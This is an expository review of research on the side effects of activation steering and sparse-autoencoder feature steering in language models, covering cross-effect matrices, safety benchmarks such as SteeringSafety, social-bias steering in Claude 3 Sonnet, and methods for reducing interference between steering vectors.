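Additivity is still useful because it makes combined edits predictable. Suppose the science feature raises science by 2 and past tense by 1, while the past-tense feature raises past tense by 2 and science by 0.5. Turning up the science feature and turning down the past-tense feature by half as much would raise science by 1.75 and leave the tense unchanged. This calculation also assumes that effects are proportional to strength and reverse when a feature is turned down, which the test of additivity doesn't guarantee.

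Suppressing several features together can cause damage that suppressing any one of them does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B, which they had labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, each by the same amount as before, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. A strict test found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that changed the size and angle of the activation by about as much produced them in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features produced them in none of 360.

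In Gemma-2-2B, turning up three features together broke 58% of the answers to unrelated prompts, while turning up one of them by the same amount broke none. The combined step is longer, but random steps as long as the combined one broke only 1.7%. These results don't contradict the additive log-odds, which were measured for pairs of features and single concepts. Several small changes may add up smoothly in a probe's reading and still stop the model from writing usable answers.

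### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Another explanation for the side effects is that the feature that best detects a concept is the wrong one to steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes *input features*, which capture patterns in the text a model reads, from *output features*, which change the words it writes, and scores each feature for both roles.

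Both scores start from the 20 tokens whose word vectors best match the feature's decoder vector. These are the tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the model's output. The *input score* looks at the tokens in real text on which the feature is most active, and gives the share of them that appear in this list. For the *output score*, the researchers turn the feature up strongly while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then find the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

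P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank among all |V| tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. A feature that makes one of its tokens the model's top choice, with a probability of 0.8, scores about 0.8.

Two features of Gemma-2-2B show how much input and output scores can differ. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately didn't make the model produce the word, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

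The word "school" is a sensible continuation if the model now treats the current word as "primary". The first section's standard was that later computation should proceed from the new value. The edit may have met that standard by changing the model's representation of what it had read. Someone who wanted the model to write about primary things would still call it a failure.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Both scores were low in the next layers, and the initial pattern was reversed in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that go with the detected word. For example, one that detects "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

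Choosing features by their output scores improved steering on *AxBench*, the steering benchmark described earlier. The table gives the results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports compares the last row with the first. Compared with the researchers' own measurement of all the features, the gain is 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features score badly, so the remaining concepts may be easier than the full set used to test the other methods.

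Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen for detecting a topic steered well even without this filter. The two results are easier to reconcile because the studies define detection differently. A high input score requires a feature to be active on the same words that it promotes, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that were active across much of a post on the right topic. A low input score therefore doesn't mean that a feature fails to detect its concept. For instance, a feature could be active throughout a discussion of baseball and promote words about baseball, but still have an input score of zero.

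Better feature selection doesn't necessarily reduce side effects either. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen for their influence on the final probe, which they estimated from gradients. Steering had much larger effects on the log-odds, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. That makes sense, because the method selects features for a large effect on the target and doesn't penalise other effects. The output score doesn't measure unintended changes in tense or sentiment either. Nor does *AxBench*, which rates whether the text includes the target concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction.

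A feature's label can also leave out its main effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was most active when the model denied having personal feelings as an AI. Turning it down reduced such disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%, but raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied and coherent as before, so a check for broken text would have missed this change. Each figure comes from only 36 answers to three prompts, but the change in voice is too large to be due to chance.

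Computing output scores requires intervening on each feature, while *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tries to predict the side effects of steering from how crowded the decoder vectors are around a feature.

### One feature, different effects in different contexts

Turning a feature up or down changes the activation along a fixed direction, the feature's decoder vector. The effect on the output can still vary, because later layers combine the change with the rest of the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this effect varies in Gemma-2-2B.

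They took a feature that was active in many prompts, removed it from each, and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. If z is the feature's activity in prompt c and d is its decoder vector, the removal changes the activation by −zd. The change in the logits is

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with it

To see whether a feature pushes the output in one consistent direction, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between the changes Δ(c) over every pair of prompts. The average is 1 if all the changes point the same way, and slightly below zero if half the prompts give one change and half give its exact opposite. The researchers then looked for looser patterns, such as changes that all lie within a few dimensions.

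They first tested features involved in changing a city's country, using the *RAVEL* data and SAEs with about 65,000 features each. The table includes only features that were active and had a measurable effect in at least eight prompts. Matryoshka SAEs are a variant of Top-K SAEs.

| SAE | Features tested | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
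| Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Only 25 of 10,632 features, or about 0.2%, had one consistent direction. The rest mostly had diffuse effects or fitted none of the categories.

Some features help the model use information in the prompt, such as by copying a word or applying a made-up rule. Tests on four tasks and three SAEs found 239 of these features, counting repeats across tasks, but only three had a consistent direction. Yet removing nine of them together lowered accuracy on a matching task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. A feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it can strongly affect accuracy without having a fixed effect on the output.

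The same reasoning limits what the study implies about side effects. If an edit changes the country that a model assigns to Paris, "France" should become less likely after one question and "French" after another, so the logits change in different directions even though the same concept has changed. The results do show that a feature can't be judged by its decoder vector or by one prompt, because its effect in the next prompt may be quite different.

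The 0.2% figure also depends on which features the researchers tested. For ReLU SAEs, the selection procedure picked 12,900 features for country alone, a fifth of the SAE's features. Many of them probably contribute little, and a weak feature could easily have an inconsistent effect. Hoang and colleagues used at most 64 prompts per feature and edited only one layer of one model. They also removed features at their natural strength, so their results may not hold when a feature is turned up to several times its usual maximum.

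### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Side effects had already appeared in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered it with 29 features related to social bias and politics, taken from the largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The researchers ran the same tests on every feature, including tests of general knowledge. For all 29, steering factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but factors outside that range quickly made the model worse.

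Even within it, steering a feature changed more than its label suggested. The table shows the changes as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5, with the last two rows in percentage points.

| Feature | Measured outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |

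The gender feature affected age bias more than gender bias, although it didn't seem to be active in discussions of age. The abortion feature affected answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did. It also worked well on its target, raising the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points.

Some changes outside a feature's topic are expected or useful. Turning up a feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which is what one might want from a neutral model choosing between two options. A feature for left-wing politics reduced both anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers, as one would expect from its label. A feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias in all nine categories tested without reducing accuracy, and such a broad effect is helpful if the goal is to reduce social bias in general.

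Some of the damage from steering may be unrelated to the chosen concept. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered the small model Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests. It also refused more safe requests, and its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell. The model never refused a test question, so refusals didn't cause the lower scores. Steering an unrelated feature lowered the scores by a similar amount, so steering itself seems to be harmful. A more accurate feature for refusal might not fix this.

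The link between abortion and immigration looks different because ordinary instructions can also produce it. In the appendix to the Anthropic study, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) told the model to hold certain views on abortion, then asked it about both topics.

| Views compared | Rise in anti-abortion answers | Rise in anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generally for abortion rights to generally against | 70 points | 35 points |
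| Strongly for abortion rights to strongly against | 55 points | 8 points |
| Abortion feature, factor −5 to 5 | 50 points | 22 points |

None of these instructions mentioned immigration. With the moderate pair, the effect on immigration was half the size of the effect on abortion, a slightly higher proportion than with steering. With the strong pair it was much smaller, so the comparison depends heavily on the wording. The experiments were also noisy, with ten sampled answers per question, and steering changed how the model processed the question as well as how it answered.

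Still, the results make it plausible that the model itself links the two opinions, perhaps because they often appear together in its training text. If so, even a perfectly accurate abortion feature would change the answers about immigration.

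## Measuring how steering one behaviour changes others

Anthropic's researchers found the link between the abortion feature and immigration because they had chosen to test both topics. Most steering studies check only a few outcomes, so they can miss unexpected side effects. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, noted that many steering papers either ignored the damage to a model's performance or measured it in ways that understated it. A more thorough approach is to steer many behaviours one at a time and score every answer on all of them.

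### Building a cross-effect matrix

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviours in three language models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A behaviour here is a concept that someone can judge by reading an answer, such as empathy, caution with numbers or a habit of giving examples. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Make a direction for each behaviour and check that it works. The researchers take the difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts and add it at a layer near the middle of the model. They keep a direction only if it moves the behaviour's own score the right way in at least one set of prompts and doesn't significantly move it the wrong way in any.
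2. Find the widest range of strengths that leaves the text intact. Within this range, the answers must not repeat themselves too much. Their *perplexity*, which measures how surprising the unsteered model finds them, may rise by at most 20%.
3. Vary the strength. The model answers 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each. The prompts come from six sets: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a model can calm someone down, for example, only if the user is upset.
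4. Score every answer on all 67 behaviours. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, rates nearly all of them from 1 to 4. This takes more than 8 million ratings for each steered model.
5. Fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt, and average the slopes over the prompts.
6. Correct for the number of tests. Gemma-3-4B has 3,432 combinations of a steered behaviour and another measured one. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 would look significant even if steering had no side effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5%.
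7. Repeat the measurement with random directions, to see whether any push of similar size would have the same effect.

If s_jp(α) is the score for behaviour j on prompt p at strength α, steps 5 and 6 use

β_ijp = Σ (α − ᾱ) s_jp(α) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

M_ij = average of β_ijp over prompts,  Δ_ij = wᵢ M_ij

Here i is the steered behaviour and wᵢ is the width of its range of strengths. The M_ij form the *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Δ_ij is the slope expressed as a change in score over the full range of strengths. For example, suppose the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02, and the fitted score for giving examples rises from 2.0 to 2.9 over that range. The slope is then 0.9/0.04 = 22.5, and Δ is 0.9 points.

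In Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman's work on face generators, every edit had to change the target by the same amount. Ong and colleagues instead steer along each direction as far as they can before the text breaks down. Δ therefore shows how much a direction can disturb other behaviours within that limit, but not how much disturbance comes with a given change in the target.

### A third to a half of the pairs

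The table gives the main results. A "pair" is a behaviour that is steered and a different behaviour that is measured, so steering A and measuring B is a different pair from steering B and measuring A.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions that worked, out of 67 | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per direction | 22 | 32 | 33 |
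| Median significant change, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant changes above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The researchers warn against comparing effect sizes between models, because the ranges of steering strengths differ greatly. The largest step for each direction was between 0.8% and 6% of the length of a typical activation on Gemma-3-4B, and between 30% and 80% on Qwen2.5-7B.

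The typical side effect is small. A change of 0.25 points is measured across the whole range, from the strongest suppression of the steered behaviour to its strongest amplification, so steering an unmodified model in one direction would produce about half that change. The number of side effects also depends on the tolerance. If a behaviour that changes by up to half a point counts as "fixed", the share of pairs affected falls from 33% to about 2% on Gemma-3-4B and from about half to 11% on the two larger models, where each direction still affects about seven behaviours.

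Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. However, this test covered only six cells of the matrix, with one random seed. Random directions are also a weak control, since most of them point where activations barely vary. A stricter control would split the same prompts into two groups at random and use the difference between the groups' mean activations as the direction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of this kind in its benchmark of steering methods.

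Some directions had much wider effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine. Steering towards clear explanations of policy produced the largest single change, raising initiative by 1.09 points.

Steering towards minimal answers lowered initiative, which means volunteering suggestions the user didn't ask for, by 0.90 points. A minimal answer leaves such suggestions out, so this change is close to what the second section called entailed. To estimate how many side effects are of this kind, Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviours that almost never score high together in ordinary answers. These pairs made up 12 to 17% of the significant effects between steerable behaviours, almost exactly their share of all pairs of steerable behaviours. So most of the side effects don't follow from how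 the behaviours are defined.

### Longer answers and shorter ones

Many of the effects share one pattern. Suppose steering behaviour i makes answers more elaborate by an amount aᵢ, and each unit of elaboration changes the score of behaviour j by bⱼ. The side effect is then

Δ_ij = aᵢbⱼ

A single pattern of this form explains about 64% of the variance in each of the three matrices. Directions at one end produce more initiative, examples and background for learners, while those at the other end produce punchier, more minimal text.

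The pattern doesn't seem to come from the judge giving similar scores to related behaviours, because in unsteered answers the strongest shared pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance in scores. Length alone doesn't explain it either. A model in which steering changes an answer's length, and length changes its scores, explained only 11 to 19% of the variance in side effects, and the pattern remained after the researchers removed the usual relationship between length and score. Steering seems to change what the answers contain as well as how long they are.

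Someone who only wants to keep answers from getting longer or shorter could therefore track one quantity instead of dozens, but it wouldn't capture every side effect. When Ong and colleagues subtracted the shared pattern, at least 80% of the significant effects kept their sign. For 43 to 50% of them, most of the effect came from something other than that pattern.

### Effects that run in opposite directions

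On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps thorough answers include some caveats, but too many leave less room for other content. Of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this. This doesn't seem to be noise, because when the researchers repeatedly split the prompts in half, both effects kept their signs across the two halves at least 95% of the time.

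In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as it wrote summaries. Steering towards toxicity made the summaries more negative, but steering sentiment had no significant effect on toxicity. Their explanation is that toxic text is usually negative, but most negative text isn't toxic.

The difference between reading and writing vectors can produce opposite signs even in a linear system. Take the readers from the first section, (1, 0) for sentiment and (0.6, 0.8) for formality, and suppose a researcher has found these two writing vectors:

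| Vector added | Sentiment | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| For sentiment, (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
| For formality, (−0.5, 1.625) | −0.5 | +1 |

Each vector raises its own target by 1. Steering toward positive sentiment also makes the text more formal, but steering toward formality makes it less positive. The first side effect is the dot product of the sentiment writer with the formality reader, and the second is the dot product of the formality writer with the sentiment reader. The two can differ, even in sign, because they are computed from different vectors.

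Researchers often try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. In this example it is −0.29, which wrongly suggests that steering sentiment would lower formality. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. When the actual effects have opposite signs, one of those predictions must be wrong.

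Ong and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity predicts side effects by fitting the relationship on some behaviours and predicting the effects for others. Plain cosine similarity explained 19% of the variance on Qwen2.5-7B, 6% on Gemma-3-4B and 1% on Gemma-3-12B. The best of five variants reached 23%. This variant first rescales the space so that directions in which activations normally vary a lot count for less. The rescaling improved predictions on the Gemma models but not on Qwen, and choosing the right version requires measuring the side effects first.

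Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. When two behaviours affect each other with opposite signs, a symmetric measure can get one of the signs right, and it can get both right for every other pair. If 18 to 26% of pairs have opposite signs, the best symmetric measure would predict 87 to 91% of the signs correctly. Most of cosine similarity's failure must therefore have another cause, such as the difference between the vector that writes a behaviour and the one that reads it.

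The same problem affects a common safety check, which compares a new steering vector with the model's refusal direction. In the three models, the similarity between these vectors did not correlate positively with the measured change in refusal. Steering towards harmless traits can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) warns that standard tests for unintended changes can miss this.

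### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues' own forecast represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector vᵢ and the affected behaviour by a probe rⱼ. The probe reads activations four or five layers after the edit, so the forecast also has to estimate what the layers in between do to the vector. For this it uses a matrix W, fitted by linear regression to predict the later activation from the earlier one:

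predicted M_ij = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Suppose the steering vector is v = (1, 0) and the later probe is r = (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so comparing them directly predicts no side effect. But if the layers in between add 0.4 times the first coordinate to the second, the matrix W for those layers turns v into (1, 0.4). The predicted side effect is then the dot product of Wv with r, which is 0.4.

Both W and the probes come from 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers, so the forecast needs no steering. The full matrix requires about 128,000 steered answers. The forecast also covers affected behaviours that have no working steering vector, because each one needs only a probe.

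The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose probes worked reliably on ordinary text. For each new steering direction, they ranked the side effects from strongest suppression to strongest amplification and compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
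| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, rescaled | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied to the real shift after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Side effects of the most similar measured direction | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

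The forecast beats the other methods that need no steering, but much better predictions are possible. The probes seem to limit accuracy more than the matrix W does, because even giving them the true change in activations from the steered model (fifth row) clearly improved the predictions on only one model. When the researchers refitted the probes to measured side effects and tested them on new directions, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations evidently contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

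Ong and colleagues emphasise how well the forecast predicts whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would be right in 50 to 58% of cases. But plain cosine similarity did almost as well on its own top tenth, with 66%, 75% and 67%, according to the paper's appendix. In a matched comparison, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance on any of the models. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking the effects and in covering behaviours without a steering vector.

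It also misses most large effects. The tenth of pairs it flagged included only 18 to 23% of the pairs whose measured effects were in the top tenth, though it predicted the correct sign for at least 90% of the large effects it did flag.

If someone has already measured other directions on the same model, picking the behaviours that changed most on average under those directions finds more of a new direction's largest side effects than the forecast does. Five behaviours picked this way included between two and three of the largest effects, compared with between one and two for the forecast's top five. Some behaviours change easily whatever the researcher steers. The identity of the measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the identity of the steered behaviour explained 5 to 15%. A sensible audit would always test the behaviours known to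 be sensitive and use the forecast mainly to choose additional ones.

### Measuring safety with existing tests

*SteeringSafety* takes its outcomes from existing tests instead of scoring every answer on a common list of behaviours. It covers nine areas related to safety with 18 data sets, and compares five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. If y_d is the score on data set d before steering and y′_d the score after it, the two main measures are

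effectiveness = average over target data sets of (y′_d − y_d)/(1 − y_d)

entanglement = √[average over other data sets of (y′_d − y_d)²]

Entanglement counts improvements as well as losses, and squaring the changes gives large ones more weight. If one of 16 data sets changes by 20 percentage points and the others stay the same, the ordinary average change is 1.25 points but the entanglement is 5.

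Reasoning was nearly unaffected, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or promoting a brand, and in moral and political judgements. In these areas, average entanglement exceeded 10% on Llama and was about 5% on the other two models. The worst decline in a social behaviour was 76%. Testing only the steered model's reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

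Steering toward the same target could also have opposite side effects in different models. Steering to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, moved Gemma's answers on political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the models, the shifts ranged from 28% left to 25% right. On Qwen, one method of reducing implicit bias increased explicit bias. Results from one model are therefore weak evidence about another, although the patterns were similar across three sizes of Qwen, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

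The benchmark also divides effectiveness by entanglement to compare the methods. This ratio can be high even when steering changes the target no more than anything else, because effectiveness is measured relative to the remaining room for improvement and entanglement isn't. Suppose a model already scores 90% on a test of bias. Raising this to 92% closes a fifth of the gap to 100%, so effectiveness is 0.2. If every other data set also changes by 2 percentage points, entanglement is 0.02 and the ratio is 10. The ratios above 7 for bias steering may partly reflect this, since the models started with high scores and effectiveness stayed below 20%.

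A single score for the target behaviour can also mislead. In a 2025 workshop study, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models to reduce social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes. The aggregate bias scores did not show this difference.

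Steering can reduce the share of stereotyped answers without reducing their number. Suppose a model gives 50 stereotyped answers, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 20 unrelated ones. Stereotyped answers make up 62.5% of the 80 relevant ones. If steering turns all the unrelated answers into ones that contradict the stereotype, this share falls to the ideal 50%, but the model still gives 50 stereotyped answers. Reporting all three counts would reveal this.

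### Losses of fluency and relevance

The side effects in the cross-effect matrix occurred at steering strengths that passed the check for intact text, except for three directions on Gemma-3-4B, so fluent answers are not evidence that other behaviours have stayed the same. At greater strengths, the text gets worse too.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. As the steering strength increased, the trait score rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The study didn't measure how steering one behaviour affected the other 49.

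For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on the target, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. For famous people, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply facts about a person's life. Across all behaviours, steering averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. These averages cover all trials. If those trials include the greatest steering strengths, where both scores approach zero, the averages understate how well steering performs at a well-chosen strength.

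Braun and colleagues studied a more practical task, summarising conversations, news and scientific articles, in 13 models. They steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. A strength of 1 added the average difference in the model's activations between texts with and without the property. Summary quality fell substantially at strengths above 2, or above 1 for toxicity. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. A sentiment classifier would count an invented happy event as a success, so the researchers also had to compare the summaries with reference texts.

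Steering one of the four properties had few side effects on the others, apart from the effect of toxicity on sentiment. This doesn't contradict the cross-effect matrix, because four broad properties have far fewer chances to overlap than 67 related behaviours, and a summary can change less than an answer to an open question. The training texts for each direction were also meant to differ mainly in the target property.

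Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 11 measures of side effects, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and bias. They varied each method's strength and found that side effects generally grew with the effect on the target. No method that edits activations made a model express the target concept more strongly than a good prompt did without causing larger side effects overall. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures.

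The methods learned their directions from English data. When Yang and colleagues tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target concept was often as strong as in English, but relevance and fluency fell further. A range of steering strengths that is safe in one language may therefore be too wide in another.

These results favour prompting where a prompt can produce the intended behaviour. But prompting can also affect other concepts, as when instructions about abortion changed Claude's answers about immigration. The comparison also depends on how one combines the 11 measures, so a user who cares mostly about one of them, such as truthfulness, could rank the methods differently.

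### Model judges and small models

The studies differ in what they could have detected:

| Study | Model size, in billions of parameters | Steering targets | Side effects measured | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 4–12 | 47–52 behaviours | 66 other behaviours | Model judge |
| *SteeringSafety* | 1.5–8 | 5 safety properties | Other safety tests | Answer matching and model judges |
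| Bas and Novak | 8 | 50 behaviours | Coherence and relevance | Model judge |
| Braun and colleagues | 0.6–70 | 4 text properties | Other properties and summary quality | Classifiers and text statistics |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 and 9 | 500 concepts | 11 measures | Standard tests and model judges |

Four of the five rely at least partly on language models to score answers. If the scoring model doesn't distinguish between two behaviours, a change in one will be recorded as a side effect on the other. Ong and colleagues rescored some of the answers with a model from a different family, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect random errors or the quirks of one model, but two models can still make the same mistake.

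The comparison with human ratings, which covered 15 behaviours with 20 answers each, was less reassuring. Only four behaviours reached the required rank correlation of 0.70: empathy, the use of analogies, simplicity for beginners and the detection of harmful intent. Initiative and giving examples, which appear in many of the largest side effects, did not. The only rater was one of the paper's authors, who corrected ratings drafted by a language model. With 20 answers, a true correlation of 0.70 could easily come out as 0.45 or 0.85, so some of the failures may be due to chance. The matrix is good evidence that steering changes many things a model judge can detect, but weaker evidence that people would give those changes the same names.

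Model size may also affect these results, and not all in the same way. Braun and colleagues found that larger models kept their text quality at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Asymmetry seems to persist in larger models: *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports asymmetric side effects in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course* (2025), tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that their effectiveness varied substantially. The largest model with a full cross-effect matrix here has 12 billion parameters, so the share of behaviours that steering would disturb in a much larger model could be higher or lower than half.

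## Diagnosing and reducing side effects

Side effects have several causes, and the remedy for one can make another worse. A useful first check is to steer at several strengths and divide each side effect by the change in the target concept. If the ratio stays about the same, the steering vector probably contains some of the concept that changed unintentionally. If the ratio rises with strength, the steering is probably too strong. If the ratio differs a lot between kinds of input, it may help to steer only on some of them.

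### Overlapping directions

The obvious way to remove overlap is to subtract it, as the first section did for sentiment and formality. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, using the Big Five personality traits and two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Mistral. They made a vector for each trait from texts that scored high or low on it, then adjusted all five vectors together until they were exactly perpendicular. A language model rated the steered answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the difference in Llama's ratings between steering a trait up and steering it down, along with the largest change in any other trait.

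| Steered trait | Target, original vectors | Largest side effect, original | Target, perpendicular vectors | Largest side effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

On average, removing the overlap reduced the largest side effect only from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral. The scale allows a difference of at most 4 points, so the steering was strong enough to push several traits close to their limits. Removing the overlap might have helped more with weaker steering.

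Fluency was also lower with the perpendicular vectors. Answers steered towards openness scored about 4.4, compared with 5.0 for ordinary steering, and answers steered away from it scored 2.8, compared with 3.8. The figures for ordinary steering come from an earlier paper by the same group, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

Two steering vectors can be perpendicular to each other and still affect each other's concepts. In the first section's example, the readers for sentiment and formality were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher uses these as steering vectors and makes them perpendicular by the same method, they become (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The new sentiment vector still raises formality by 0.33 for each unit of sentiment, down from 0.6. To remove the side effect completely, the sentiment vector has to be perpendicular to the formality *reader*,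 which is still (0.6, 0.8).

Later layers can also mix concepts that the edit separated. As in Ong and colleagues' forecast, the side effect depends on how those layers transform the steering vector, which can't be determined from the angle between two steering vectors at the edited layer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the overlap between the same two tone vectors varied with depth, from nearly perpendicular to strongly opposed, so moving the edit to another layer replaces one pattern of interference with another.

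Some of the interference may come from the text. A warm and curious answer also seems less anxious, so a judge might lower its neuroticism score whichever vector produced it. A researcher can look for the source of the interference by measuring the other concept with a probe at the edited layer and at later ones. If the probe's reading changes at the edited layer, the vectors overlap, and subtracting the steering vector's component along the probe direction should help. If the reading changes only at later layers, the correction has to take those layers into account. If only the judge's score changes, the two traits may be hard to separate in any text.

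Other studies of personality broadly agree that making vectors perpendicular is not enough to prevent side effects. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that removing the overlap between vectors made almost no difference to behaviour. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the earlier paper by Bhandari's group, strict orthogonality substantially weakened the steering. However, side effects can be small even without correction. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also made answers more careless, but this effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

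Using several vectors at once causes another problem, because each one changes the activations that the next one acts on. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains each trait's vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. This greatly reduced the overlap between the five vectors, but the method still needs testing on larger models.

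### Disturbing more than necessary

Two edits can have the same effect on the target concept but do very different amounts of damage elsewhere. This suggests looking for the smallest change that has the intended effect. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives the smallest change that erases a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it.

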